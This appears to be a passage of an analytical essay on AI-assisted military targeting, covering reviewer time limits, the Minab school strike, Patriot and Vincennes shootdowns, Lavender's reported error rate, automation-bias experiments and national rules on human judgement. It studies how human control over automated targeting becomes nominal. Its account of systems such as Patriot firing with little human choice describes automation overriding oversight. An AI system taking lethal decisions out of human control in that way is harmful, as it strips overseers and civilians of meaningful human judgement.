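*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026, and that the total after a month was 13,000. Before the war, the 18th Airborne Corps had used Maven to cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100, according to Kahn and colleagues' West Point paper. With 20 people, the corps matched a cell that had more than 2,000 support staff. Much of that staff's work was surely drudgery. But if they spent only 5% of their time questioning what they were given, that was equivalent to 100 people doing so full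 time, five times the size of the new team.

### How long a reviewer has

If n reviewers share N nominations an hour equally, each nomination gets:

t = 3,600n / N seconds

Twenty reviewers who face 1,000 nominations an hour have 72 seconds for each.

| Nominations an hour | 10 reviewers | 20 reviewers | 50 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 minutes | 12 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 1,000 | 36 seconds | 72 seconds | 3 minutes |
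| 3,000 | 12 seconds | 24 seconds | 1 minute |

These are upper limits. The 72 seconds fall to 60 if the reviewers rest for ten minutes in each hour, or to 36 if two people have to check every nomination independently. In 72 seconds a person can probably look at one image and read a short summary, but not phone the analyst who wrote it.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators' time to review targets was "exceedingly small". The published totals neither confirm nor refute this, because the US military has not released the number of reviewers or the number of targets they rejected. If one team of 20 had worked eight-hour shifts and reviewed every target struck on the first day, it would have had nearly ten minutes for each of the 1,000 targets. Over the first month, the same team would have had about 22 minutes for each of the 13,000 targets. But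 reviewers also have to look at the nominations they turn down. If they rejected nine for every one they accepted, the first-day average would fall to less than a minute. Planners also usually prepare the targets for the first day of a war well in advance, which would have left much more time for review.

When nominations arrive faster than people can check them properly, somebody has to decide what happens to the excess. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 hourly nominations are wrong and there are 20 reviewers. In an hour, they can do 400 three-minute checks, which catch 80% of the wrong nominations they examine, or 1,000 72-second checks, which catch 40%. Neither kind of check rejects a valid target.

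| Rule | Valid targets struck | Wrong targets struck |
|---|---|---|
| Check everything for 72 seconds | 950 | 30 |
| Check 400 for three minutes and hold the rest | 380 | 4 |
| Check 400 for three minutes and strike the rest unchecked | 950 | 34 |

The detection rates are invented, and they matter less here than the gap between the second row and the others. Even if reviewers are equally diligent in every row, the number of people killed by mistake varies more than sevenfold. The officer who decides whether unchecked targets wait or go ahead therefore makes a more consequential judgement than any reviewer. If he makes the excess wait, he gives up 570 valid targets an hour, which a commander under attack might reasonably refuse to do.

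Pressure for more targets can also lower the quality of the nominations. O'Connor, citing Axios, writes that by July the head of US Central Command had told Washington that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted. When obvious military sites run out, a larger share of new nominations is likely to be doubtful, and a check that was good enough in the first week will let more mistakes through. Feldstein thinks leaders confused speed and scale with victory. If so, reviewers were under pressure to keep up a rate whose military value nobody had established.

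### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US strike hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. It killed at least 156 people, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to Iranian officials cited in *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026). Some other reports give higher totals.

A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The finding covers Minab and a second strike that day, which hit a sports centre and residential area in the city of Lamerd and killed 22 civilians. An American official told Yeung that the administration did not find the report credible. The Pentagon had not published its own findings by late November, so most of what is known about how the targeting went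 wrong comes from unnamed officials speaking to journalists.

By these accounts, the mistake was years old. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the United States had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff later reviewed the building several times using seven-year-old imagery, but no one updated the database.

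More time for each reviewer would not have corrected this, because a reviewer who had only the old record had little reason to doubt it. Semafor points out that new walls and a separate entrance were visible from space, and that public information showed a school at the site, but someone had to compare recent pictures with old ones to see the change. The reviewers may have had enough time and still lacked the information they needed to make their approval meaningful, which would make this a case of what Ingvild Bode calls "nominal human control".

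Old records become dangerous in large numbers. If a share q of sites changes use each year, the chance that a record is wrong after y years is:

1 − (1 − q)^y

If q is 1% a year, about 68 of every 1,000 seven-year-old records are wrong. Even at 0.1%, about seven are. Most of the records used in February were presumably newer, so these figures don't estimate the actual errors. But they suggest that a force that strikes 1,000 sites in a day needs much more recent records than one that strikes ten.

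A second account, reported by CNN and relayed in Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD, İran'daki okul saldırısında istihbaratın uyarılarını dikkate almadı* (2026), puts more of the blame on particular people. In this account, senior commanders disregarded warnings that the intelligence on Iranian targets was old. Intelligence and military officials had exchanged messages about re-examining such targets. Both accounts could be true, because the specific note about the school may have got lost while the general warning got through. Losing the note would be a failure of procedure, but commanders who heard the general warning and went ahead would have made a judgement.

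American doctrine makes commanders responsible for telling military from civilian sites, but "target vetting", a check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, is optional. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting for Minab, though a former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip the step on the first day of a campaign.

None of the public evidence establishes that Maven or Claude made the mistake. The New York Times reported that investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, and Semafor's sources blamed humans. Lawfare argues that the problem lies in the Defense Department's own practice rather than in the use of AI in the chain. That seems right about the origin of the error, which predates the software, but the software may still have sped the error along. A program that turns an outdated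 entry into a ranked, formatted target makes it look as current as everything else on the list.

The usual accuracy figures also do not measure this kind of mistake. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven correctly identified objects such as tanks about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures are now out of date, and even a perfect score would not have helped, because the building was where the database placed it. On the evidence so far, the decisive judgement in Minab came from the procedure, and also from commanders if the warnings reached them.

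Software could have caught the error. The Los Angeles Times' sources suggested automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. Such a check would have alerted a person to a decision that no reviewer in the Minab case knew they had to make. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

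Zhang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that the Pentagon was meanwhile cutting Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one. The department also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work, according to *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). Such a team would not normally examine every target. If it had tried to on the first day, ten people working around the clock would have had about 14 minutes per target, and one person would have had 86 seconds.

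Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported in July that the inquiry had been with a military command for months, while leaders delayed ordering the standard review of the intelligence. Until someone does that review, the military can't tell whether the same fault affects other entries in the database.

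### Patriot: approving what the system had already decided

The US Army's Patriot missile system has been able to engage targets automatically for decades, and official bodies have investigated deaths involving it. Its radar tracks aircraft and missiles, and the system can guide an interceptor to them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes four ways that Patriot's modes divide the work between the operator and the system.

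| Mode | What the system does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Shows a track and its data | The track has no identity and no missile launches |
| Automatic identification | Labels the track friend, unknown or hostile | The label stands and no missile launches |
| Semi-automatic engagement | Also ranks the threats | No missile launches |
| Automatic engagement | Also fires at threats that meet set conditions | A missile launches |

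In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In one, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site. In the other two, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

In the Tornado case a human approved the launch. An investigation by Britain's Ministry of Defence found that Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The classification rules were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The aircraft also returned no friendly signal, probably because its transponder had failed. The Patriot crew believed a missile was heading for them and fired in self-defence.

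The operators could have refused, but almost everything around them discouraged it. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, on the grounds that ballistic missiles leave very little time to decide. Critics said that training stressed "rote drills" over judgement, and the system had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. Kahn and colleagues write that operators had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. They quote a researcher who concluded that a semi-automatic system operated by badly trained people is in practice fully automatic.

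The decisive judgement about the Tornado came from the procedure the machine applied. The crew's approval added little, because they had about a minute and no independent view of the aircraft, and a different label would almost certainly have led them to a different decision. By the definition used here, their judgement had shifted to the system, whose rules people had written broadly enough to fit a friendly jet.

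The F/A-18 case involved even less human choice, according to Paul Scharre's account in *Army of None* (2018). The system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. A commander, intending only to prepare, ordered the battery to bring its launchers to the ready state. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. If that is what happened, the system selected the target and released the shot, and the human contribution was an order that unintentionally allowed it to fire.

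The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It blamed a chain of failures, "some human and some machine", and faulted the operating philosophy, the displays and the software. The board also reported that about 60 Patriot units were deployed while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, which gives about 2.5 million possible encounters between a battery and a friendly aircraft. The true number was lower because not every battery could see every flight. But at that scale, even one wrong classification in a million would put two or three friendly crews at risk of being shot down. Iraq's air force hardly flew, so almost every aircraft in the sky was friendly. An operator who remembered this would have had a strong reason to doubt the label, but the drills didn't teach operators to consider it.

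### The Vincennes: correct data and a wrong decision

The Navy's Aegis system can do much the same things as Patriot, including firing without a human command, but the Navy chose to rely more on people. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying an aircraft, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. Even so, the cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988, with 290 people on board.

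The crew were fighting Iranian boats at the time. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, the Stark, the year before. The crew reported a military aircraft descending, presumably to attack, but their ship's data showed it climbing.

It is less clear than short accounts suggest whether the crew overruled the system or misunderstood it. The West Point paper by Kahn and colleagues describes the crew as rejecting a correct identification. The earlier brief, which Kahn co-wrote, describes them as failing to recognise the information. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, fits the second description better. It found that Aegis had worked as designed and had recorded a climb and a transponder code of a kind that airliners use. But a sailor reported a different code, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14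 fighters. Most likely, his equipment was still reading signals from the airfield the airliner had left, where a military aircraft may have been on the ground.

Once the crew heard the aircraft called an "F-14", they seem to have interpreted later information to fit that label. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning that the aircraft was a possible threat. To overrule a system, a person has to know its output and reject it, but the captain heard most of the output from sailors who were already misreporting it. The Vincennes case is therefore weak evidence of algorithm aversion, but it does show that people can make a fatal decision with accurate equipment.

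The procedure was designed to leave the decisive judgement to the operators, and they made it. If software had labelled the aircraft from its recorded height and code, and displayed the label prominently, it might have saved 290 lives. In the Tornado case, software that labelled an aircraft automatically contributed to two deaths. An army choosing between these designs has to know whether humans or machines will have the better evidence in the situation it expects, rather than decide in general which should identify targets. The answer may change during a war.

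The Navy preferred human judgement, but its sailors still had fixed rules to follow. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 training manual that warns that friend-or-foe equipment may malfunction and advises getting other aircraft to take a look. If there is no time for that and no correct reply, the manual says, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." Riflemen can make the mistake of treating an "unknown" signal as an enemy, and the manual instructs sailors to make the same assumption. That may be a defensible rule for a warship facing a missile. But a sailor who follows it isn't identifying the contact, because whoever wrote the manual has already decided that a contact that fails to reply correctly should be treated as an enemy when there is no time to check.

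Aegis can also limit what the crew see before they make a judgement. One setting removes tracks from the display if they meet preset conditions for false tracks, such as clutter from bad weather. This usually helps a busy operator, but if the conditions are wrong, the system can remove a real track, and the operator can't object because he doesn't see the deletion.

### Lavender and the accepted error rate

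The dispute over Lavender, the Israeli targeting software used in Gaza, is about how long reviewers took and what they checked. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that the software had marked as many as 37,000 people. Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

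Israel's military denied that it used the software in this way. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. In a footnote to the West Point paper, Kahn and colleagues side with the critics of the original report, citing later reporting in the Washington Post. No official investigation has published findings that settle the matter, so the 20-second figure still rests on the testimony of a few people, which their employer disputes. Practice may also have varied between units and during the war, so both accounts could be accurate in some cases.

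If each review took 20 seconds, reviewing all 37,000 names would take about 206 hours, or little more than ten hours for a team of 20. But doubling the time would hardly have improved the check Abraham's sources described, which was whether the person marked was a man. The officers said the software sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, relatives of fighters, or people who had been given a fighter's old phone. Most of these people would pass the check. If ten of every 100 people were marked wrongly and one of those ten was a woman, the check would remove one mistake and approve the other nine, however long the reviewer listened.

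The figure of ten in 100 comes from the same report. Intelligence staff reportedly checked a random sample of several hundred marks by hand and found about 90% correct, after which the army approved wide use of the list. Statistically, this is a respectable test. With 400 names in the sample, the true error rate would probably lie between 7% and 13%, or roughly 2,600 to 4,800 of the 37,000 people. But that estimate depends on what the checkers counted as a fighter, and a sample cannot show which of the 37,000 names are wrong.

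Abraham's account therefore describes a human judgement, made once, that an error rate of about 10% was acceptable for this use. The officers also said the threshold for marking someone was lowered when commanders wanted more targets. In this account, commanders made the decisive judgement when they set the procedure, knowing roughly how often it would wrongly mark someone. The software supplied the names, and the reviewers' approval changed very few outcomes.

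According to the military, analysts made the decisive judgement because they investigated each person afresh. Kahn and colleagues attribute the results to the confidence levels that commanders accepted, an explanation that falls between the military's account and the view that the system decided. It gives more reason not to blame the machine than to credit the reviewers. If commanders had already accepted a level of confidence, an analyst who doubted a name that scored above it had no obvious ground for refusing it.

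The army could resolve much of this by releasing the share of Lavender's marks that reviewers rejected. If the software was wrong about 10% of the time and reviewers rejected 8% of its names, mostly ones marked in error, they were exercising judgement. They weren't if they rejected only 0.5%, regardless of whether they spent 20 seconds or 20 minutes on each name.

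## Whether training and display design keep trust in line with reliability

If soldiers follow wrong marks because they don't know how often their equipment fails, an army could correct this loss of judgement by telling them the failure rate through better instructions or a better display. The problem is much harder to fix if soldiers who know the failure rate still follow the equipment when it is wrong.

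### Telling soldiers how reliable the aid is

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested this with a simulated version of the rifle-mounted device that answers "friend" or "unknown". Their 24 participants had to shoot enemies and spare friends. The device's reliability varied, and the researchers told half of the participants how reliable it was.

They first needed a way to measure reliance, which earlier studies had not clearly defined. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, the closing report of the Canadian defence project behind the work, explains their solution. If the mix of friends and enemies is known, and so is the cost of each mistake, one can calculate how ready to fire a person ought to be and compare that with how ready he is. Using the measures of sensitivity and bias from the blue-force tracking experiments, where a positive bias means readiness to fire, the best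 bias after an "unknown" is:

best bias = ln[pB / ((1 − p)C)] / sensitivity

Here p is the chance that an "unknown" is an enemy, B is the good done by shooting an enemy, C is the harm done by shooting a friend, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose B equals C and a soldier's sensitivity is 2. His best bias is about 1.1 with a good aid, where p is 90%, and about 0.2 with a poor one, where p is 60%. A soldier with a bias of 0.65 in both cases relies too little on the good aid and too much on the poor one, although his average bias is right.

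"Appropriate" reliance in this sense can still be alarming. At a bias of 1.1, the soldier shoots at 98% of enemies and 54% of the friends who come up as "unknown". If shooting a friend is nine times as bad as sparing an enemy, his best bias falls to zero and he should shoot at only 16% of those friends. An army that trains soldiers to rely on an aid appropriately therefore has to decide how much worse it is to shoot a friend than to spare an enemy.

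Participants who knew how reliable the aid was relied on it more appropriately. Those who didn't know had difficulty estimating its reliability. This is the best evidence that deference to the aid can be corrected easily, though each group had only 12 people.

Another result complicates the remedy. People's stated belief about the aid's reliability was not closely related to how much they relied on it. Those who believed it was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, so Bryant interprets trust as the link between belief and reliance. A soldier might remember the reliability figure from a briefing and still act on how much he trusts the device. But with 24 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.4 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest link between belief and reliance.

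A second experiment varied how people activated the aid and how it gave its answer. These changes affected trust but generally not reliance. Soldiers' trust in an aid may therefore change when it moves from a simulator to a real device on a rifle.

The West Point cadets also responded to what they were told about reliability. They switched answers 8.5% of the time when Kahn and colleagues described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6% when they described it as still in testing, while civilians switched about equally often for both (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the advice was random either way, so the description was no guide to its quality. The cadets had good reason to believe the description, just as a soldier has good reason to believe a manual. Even so, their behaviour suggests that a wrong statement about reliability does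 the most harm to people who take such statements into account.

### Showing reliability on the display

A soldier who is told only an aid's average reliability in a briefing can't know from that figure which of its marks to doubt. Suppose the aid is right 95% of the time in half of all cases and 65% in the other half, for an average of 80%, and the soldier, unaided, is right 75% of the time in both. If he knows only the average, he should always follow the aid, and he will be right 80% of the time. If the display shows him which kind of case he is facing, he can follow the aid where it is more reliable and his own judgement elsewhere, and be right 85% of the time.

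Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) tested four formats for showing the aid's reliability live. They used two graphics, one that degraded and dimmed as reliability fell and a pie chart that showed reliability as a proportion. Each graphic was either part of the aid's identity signal or next to it.

People relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined identity and reliability, probably because a soldier can't read a combined signal without seeing how far to trust it. A separate reliability signal needs a second glance, which is easy to skip in a hurry. People were also better at telling friends from enemies when reliability was shown by a degrading graphic rather than a pie chart. A faint graphic probably helps because it attracts less attention and prompts the soldier to look harder at the person he is trying to identify. With a pie chart, he has to work out how 65% reliability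 should affect his decision to shoot.

Researchers have since applied the idea to the TAK map software. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* describes two ways to show the uncertainty of a target identification made by aided target recognition: a text label, and a dot that gives details when the user hovers over it. The dot keeps the map tidy, but a user under pressure may never hover over it, so Neyedli's results favour the label.

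### Systems that explain themselves

A reliability figure shows how often a system is right. Army researchers have built a series of experiments on the idea that an explanation might also show whether it is right in a particular case. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen et al., 2018) distinguishes three levels of explanation: what the system is doing, why it is doing it, and what it predicts will happen, including how uncertain that prediction is.

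The Autonomous Squad Member is a simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. In an experiment, participants watched for threats while keeping track of the robot on a display, which used icons to show its plan, its main reason (such as saving time) and its predictions. When the display showed all three, people understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its behaviour better, and trusted it more, without a higher workload. Also showing the robot's uncertainty brought no further benefit. But participants only had to monitor the robot, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have refused a bad suggestion from it.

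Two other projects did test that. In RoboLeader, software proposed route changes for a convoy of robotic vehicles. In IMPACT, software proposed plans for defending a base with unmanned vehicles, and college students decided which to accept.

| Experiment | Explanation | Accuracy | Workload | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLeader | Reason for the change | Better route choices | No increase | Not reported |
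| RoboLeader | Reason, plus the age of the information | No better than with no reason | Not reported | Not reported |
| IMPACT, first study | Reasons, predictions and uncertainty | Best with the fullest explanation | No increase | No increase |
| IMPACT, repeat study | The same, with uncertainty shown separately | Best with the fullest explanation | No increase | Slower |

The messages in the two RoboLeader rows differed only slightly. One read "Dense fog ahead", and the other added "1 hour", meaning that the report was an hour old. This should have helped, since fog can clear in an hour, but people could easily misread it. Those who received it accepted bad suggestions more readily and trusted the software more than those who got only the reason, so an explanation can raise trust while worsening decisions.

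In a second RoboLeader experiment, participants already had information about both routes. Explanations then helped little, and seemed to harm the performance of people who had described themselves as prone to complacency.

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments of this kind, about half of them military. Explanations generally helped people accept good proposals and reject bad ones. Only two of the experiments that measured workload found an increase. Response times fell in some experiments, rose in one and stayed the same in another. The benefits were clearest where people had to answer a proposal or supervise a machine, which is encouraging for a squad leader considering a suggested route. However, 12 of the 17 experiments used people who were not experts in the task, and none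 of them were under fire. Even one extra second could matter more to a soldier than to a student.

Explanations also seem to do little to repair trust after a failure. In the last Autonomous Squad Member study, participants watched a simulated squad whose robot sometimes misread the situation. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), people who saw an error rated the robot as less reliable even when it made no further mistakes, and their ratings recovered slowly. This happened however fully the robot explained its reasoning. The lower ratings may still be well calibrated, because a robot that has failed once is probably less reliable than one that hasn't.

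Experience and explanation may also build different kinds of trust. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* summarises an experiment by Hussein and colleagues with a simulated drone swarm. They found that trust based on the swarm's reliability made people rely on it more, while trust based on seeing how it worked led them to reject more of its wrong answers. If this holds for soldiers, letting them get used to a good system without explaining it will make them use it more but no better at catching its mistakes.

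In the largest recent test, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants approved strikes less readily when the information came from the software than from human intelligence officers, especially if many bystanders might die. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations reduced this aversion. Shereshevsky goes further in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), writing that more detailed information eliminated the gap.

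This is strong evidence that military people don't automatically defer to a targeting system and that its display affects what they approve, but much weaker evidence about whether their trust matches its reliability. Approving more strikes is an improvement only if the extra strikes are justified, and comparing approval rates can't establish that. Shereshevsky also reports no sign of automation bias, but participants could have believed both the software and the officers too readily, and comparing the two would not reveal it.

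### What trust scores miss in a crew

The US Army measured trust in a more realistic setting at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. Soldiers in one armoured vehicle controlled a second, armed robotic vehicle during live-fire gunnery. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports that three of the four crews scored at least 600 points out of 700, while the least experienced crew scored 299.

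The crews shot well but did not trust the robot. Its operators rated their agreement that it was trustworthy at an average of 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and its gunners at 3.5. The soldiers did many tasks by hand despite substantial training on the automated systems.

The soldiers may have had good reason for this, though a training officer might see it as algorithm aversion. The vehicles were early prototypes with technical faults, and their speed was limited when they drove themselves. Brewer and colleagues don't report how often the automation failed, so the trust scores can't show whether the crews trusted it too much, too little or about right.

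The gunners also rated the self-driving function poorly, although they hadn't used it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that they may have adopted the operators' opinion. In an infantry squad, one respected corporal's bad experience with a headset could similarly determine how the other eight soldiers use it, whatever the army has taught them about its reliability.

Brewer and colleagues also looked for signs of trust in what the crews said to each other. Words about perception, such as "look" and "saw", made up about 6–8% of their speech in most runs and about 4% in the lowest-scoring one. Tracking these words could become a way to monitor a crew without interrupting it with questionnaires. But the analysis covered only four runs, and a crew that finds more targets has more to say about seeing them.

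Questionnaires may poorly predict even the behaviour of the people who answer them. USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, found in a 2026 report that aviators' stated trust in automation did not predict their use of it, and that the situation mattered more. Aviators handed over tasks more often when the tasks kept changing, and complied with the automation more when their mental workload was high.

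That conflicts with Wang's finding that trust was associated with reliance. The difference may come from the questions asked, since Wang's participants rated their trust in the particular answers they received, while a pilot may trust automation in general and still prefer to fly by hand. If the aviators are the better guide to soldiers in combat, a squad leader could leave a course with an accurate opinion of his equipment and still comply with it too readily once he is overloaded.

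Some users may also ignore the system altogether. The Australian Army Research Centre published an account of realistic simulations in which participants made decisions about lethal force with an AI aid. The researchers concluded that people may not consider an aid's data at all. A better explanation can't help soldiers who don't read it, so an army would have to check what soldiers look at before it credits or blames a display for their choices.

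### What training can change

Training could start by showing soldiers that the system fails, but a single dramatic failure might only replace too much trust with too little. Barnett and Holmquist, in *Human Sergeants, Robot Soldiers*, describe a pattern from aviation research in which users trust automation completely until it fails, then distrust it almost completely.

Practice alone is also a slow way to learn how reliable an aid is, whereas an instructor can give soldiers the figure in a sentence. A soldier would need to see about 85 marks, and learn whether each was correct, to tell an aid that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 90% with ordinary statistical confidence. The drone operators who spent an hour with an aid barely distinguished 10% false alarms from 30%.

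Teaching soldiers when the system fails is probably more useful than teaching them how often it fails. *Supporting Artificial Social Intelligence With Theory of Mind* describes an experiment by Talone, who taught some participants how different surroundings, including certain materials, affected a robot's ability to detect objects. Those participants relied on the robot more appropriately and were more likely to agree with it where none of those materials were present. A soldier who knows that his thermal sight produces false marks near sun-warmed walls has a reason to doubt a mark that appears near one.

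Practice without the system should also help, because a soldier can correct a mark only if he can identify the figure himself. In the aircraft experiments, people who had done badly in practice changed their answers more often. Barnett and Holmquist add that pilots could return to manual control fairly easily in routine conditions but made many errors in abnormal ones. Armies would therefore need to switch the headsets off during difficult exercises, at night and with civilians present, and not just on easy days at the range. This inference is reasonable, but none of these experiments compared squads with and without such practice.

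Professional skill does not guarantee that operators' trust will match a system's reliability. Barnett and Holmquist cite a simulator study in which an automated system reported an engine fire that the other instruments did not confirm. The pilots reacted without checking. They presumably knew how to read an engine gauge but lacked the habit of looking at it before they acted.

General education about AI has less support. The nine-country survey suggested that a little knowledge of AI can make people overconfident in it, so a short course could have the same effect. Kahn and colleagues cite research by Romeo and Conti (2025) in support of designs that make users check the output. They also warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

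*Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Bartelt, 2026) describes a more practical approach at West Point, where cadets worked on training software that analyses their tactical decisions with autonomous weapons and gives them an ethical score. This lets cadets make mistakes without anyone dying. But if they learn to raise the score instead of questioning it, they will be learning to defer to the software, which the exercise is supposed to prevent.

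None of this shows that training caused the difference between the cadets and the civilians. To find out, the academy could randomly assign cadets to take a course on AI advice either before or after the aircraft test. Both groups would then have the same age, selection, year of testing and, on average, skill at identifying aircraft. If training explained the whole gap between 8.3% and 18.2%, about 180 trials with wrong AI advice in each group would usually be enough to detect the effect. At the rate in the original experiment, that would require roughly 165 cadets per group, and the course that supplied the volunteers had 529. If training explained only half of the gap, the groups would have to be more than four times as large, unless each cadet did more trials.

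The test should also include rounds in which the AI misses an aircraft. It should be repeated some months later to see whether the course still makes cadets more careful, because a short-lived effect would be of little use to a platoon.

### When nobody knows how reliable the system is

Wang and Neyedli could disclose the aid's reliability because they had set it themselves. An army has to estimate reliability, and the estimate may not be accurate where its soldiers will use the aid.

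Suppose an army runs 80% of its tests on open ground in daylight, where the aid is right 95% of the time, and 20% in streets at night, where it is right 60% of the time. The army prints the average, 88%, in the manual. A squad clearing a village at night then believes the aid is right 88% of the time, when it is right only 60% of the time. The army could publish both figures, but it can't measure how reliable the aid will be against a disguise the enemy hasn't invented yet.

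For identification devices, even a perfect test of the hardware isn't enough, because what an "unknown" means changes with the people nearby.

Software updates create the same problem at home. If a new version makes no mistakes in 300 tests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. Testing it 300 times in each of ten kinds of terrain and light would take 3,000 tests, and the next version would need another 3,000. An army that updates its software every month will probably test much less and issue the new version with the old reliability figure.

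A live display has the same difficulty, because its figure has to come from somewhere. The software can supply its own confidence in each mark, but a model that mistakes a farmer's hoe for a rifle may give that mark a high confidence score, and the display would then show a strong signal for a wrong mark. The more closely soldiers adjust their trust to the display, the more such an error will mislead them, as the cadets' response to a meaningless description suggests.

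Units could check marks in the field and update the reliability figure. If 40 of the last 50 marks proved correct, the true rate probably lies between 67% and 89%. That range is too wide to guide a decision to shoot, though the checks would reveal a system that had stopped working. Checking also requires someone to find out who each marked person was, which may be impossible after a firefight.

The claim that deference is merely a fault to fix holds best where the army has tested the system in the conditions its soldiers face. In those conditions, telling soldiers how reliable the system is and giving them a good display can return much of the judgement to them. In a new place or against a new enemy, an accurate display would show that the system's reliability is unknown.

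## What the rules on human judgement require

An army can issue a headset without knowing how reliable it will be in a new place, unless a rule forbids it. Several sets of rules on human judgement exist, but governments wrote most of them for weapons that find and attack targets on their own, rather than for headsets that draw a box around a man on a roof but don't attack him.

### National policies and the Red Cross

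The American standard is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Kahn and colleagues still cited the 2023 version as American policy in May 2026. The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate". American diplomats have called the word flexible, because the right level depends on the weapon and the circumstances. They have also explained that judgement doesn't require manual control. On this reading, a commander who decides when, where and why to switch on an automatic defence has exercised judgement.

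The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon could cover some infantry equipment. It includes software that identifies possible targets, points them out to an operator, ranks them or times the shot, provided that the operator still selects the target. The SMASH rifle sight, which times the shot, fits this definition closely, as would a sight that draws boxes around people. Such weapons must meet the general requirement on human judgement, but they are exempt from the review in which senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The exemption therefore depends on whether the operator really selects the target, and the directive has no test that separates selecting a man from accepting a box drawn around him. A headset with no link to a weapon is harder to classify, and an army could plausibly treat it as communications equipment.

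The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is not binding. It covers much more equipment, though, because it applies to military AI in general, including software that only advises. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. Under one provision, states should train everyone who uses such systems, or approves their use, to understand their limits and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". This includes a squad leader who accepts a suggested route. However, an army could satisfy the provision with a short course that does not change how its soldiers respond to a wrong mark.

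Britain's main document is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a Ministry of Defence directive from November 2024. It applies to AI across the ministry, whether or not the AI is in a weapon, and turns ethical principles from 2022 into duties for project teams. It also provides for named senior officers who answer for their organisation's use of AI. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, British policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement". Of the national policies here, JSP 936 covers a headset most clearly, but because it is an internal directive, civilians harmed by a mistaken attack could not enforce it.

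The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, treats autonomous weapons and decision support as separate problems. Its campaign paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". For several years, the ICRC has held that decision-support software may inform people who decide on the use of force but must not replace the judgements that the law requires of them. It has also warned that armies may need to slow the process down to allow time for those judgements.

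The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, addressed the UN Security Council on 24 November 2026. The title of her speech (ICRC, 2026) called for no "weapon, technology or method of war" to put the fighting beyond human control. A headset is a technology, so the appeal covers it, but the appeal is too general to help a procurement officer judge when a display takes away too much human control.

### What the UN talks produced

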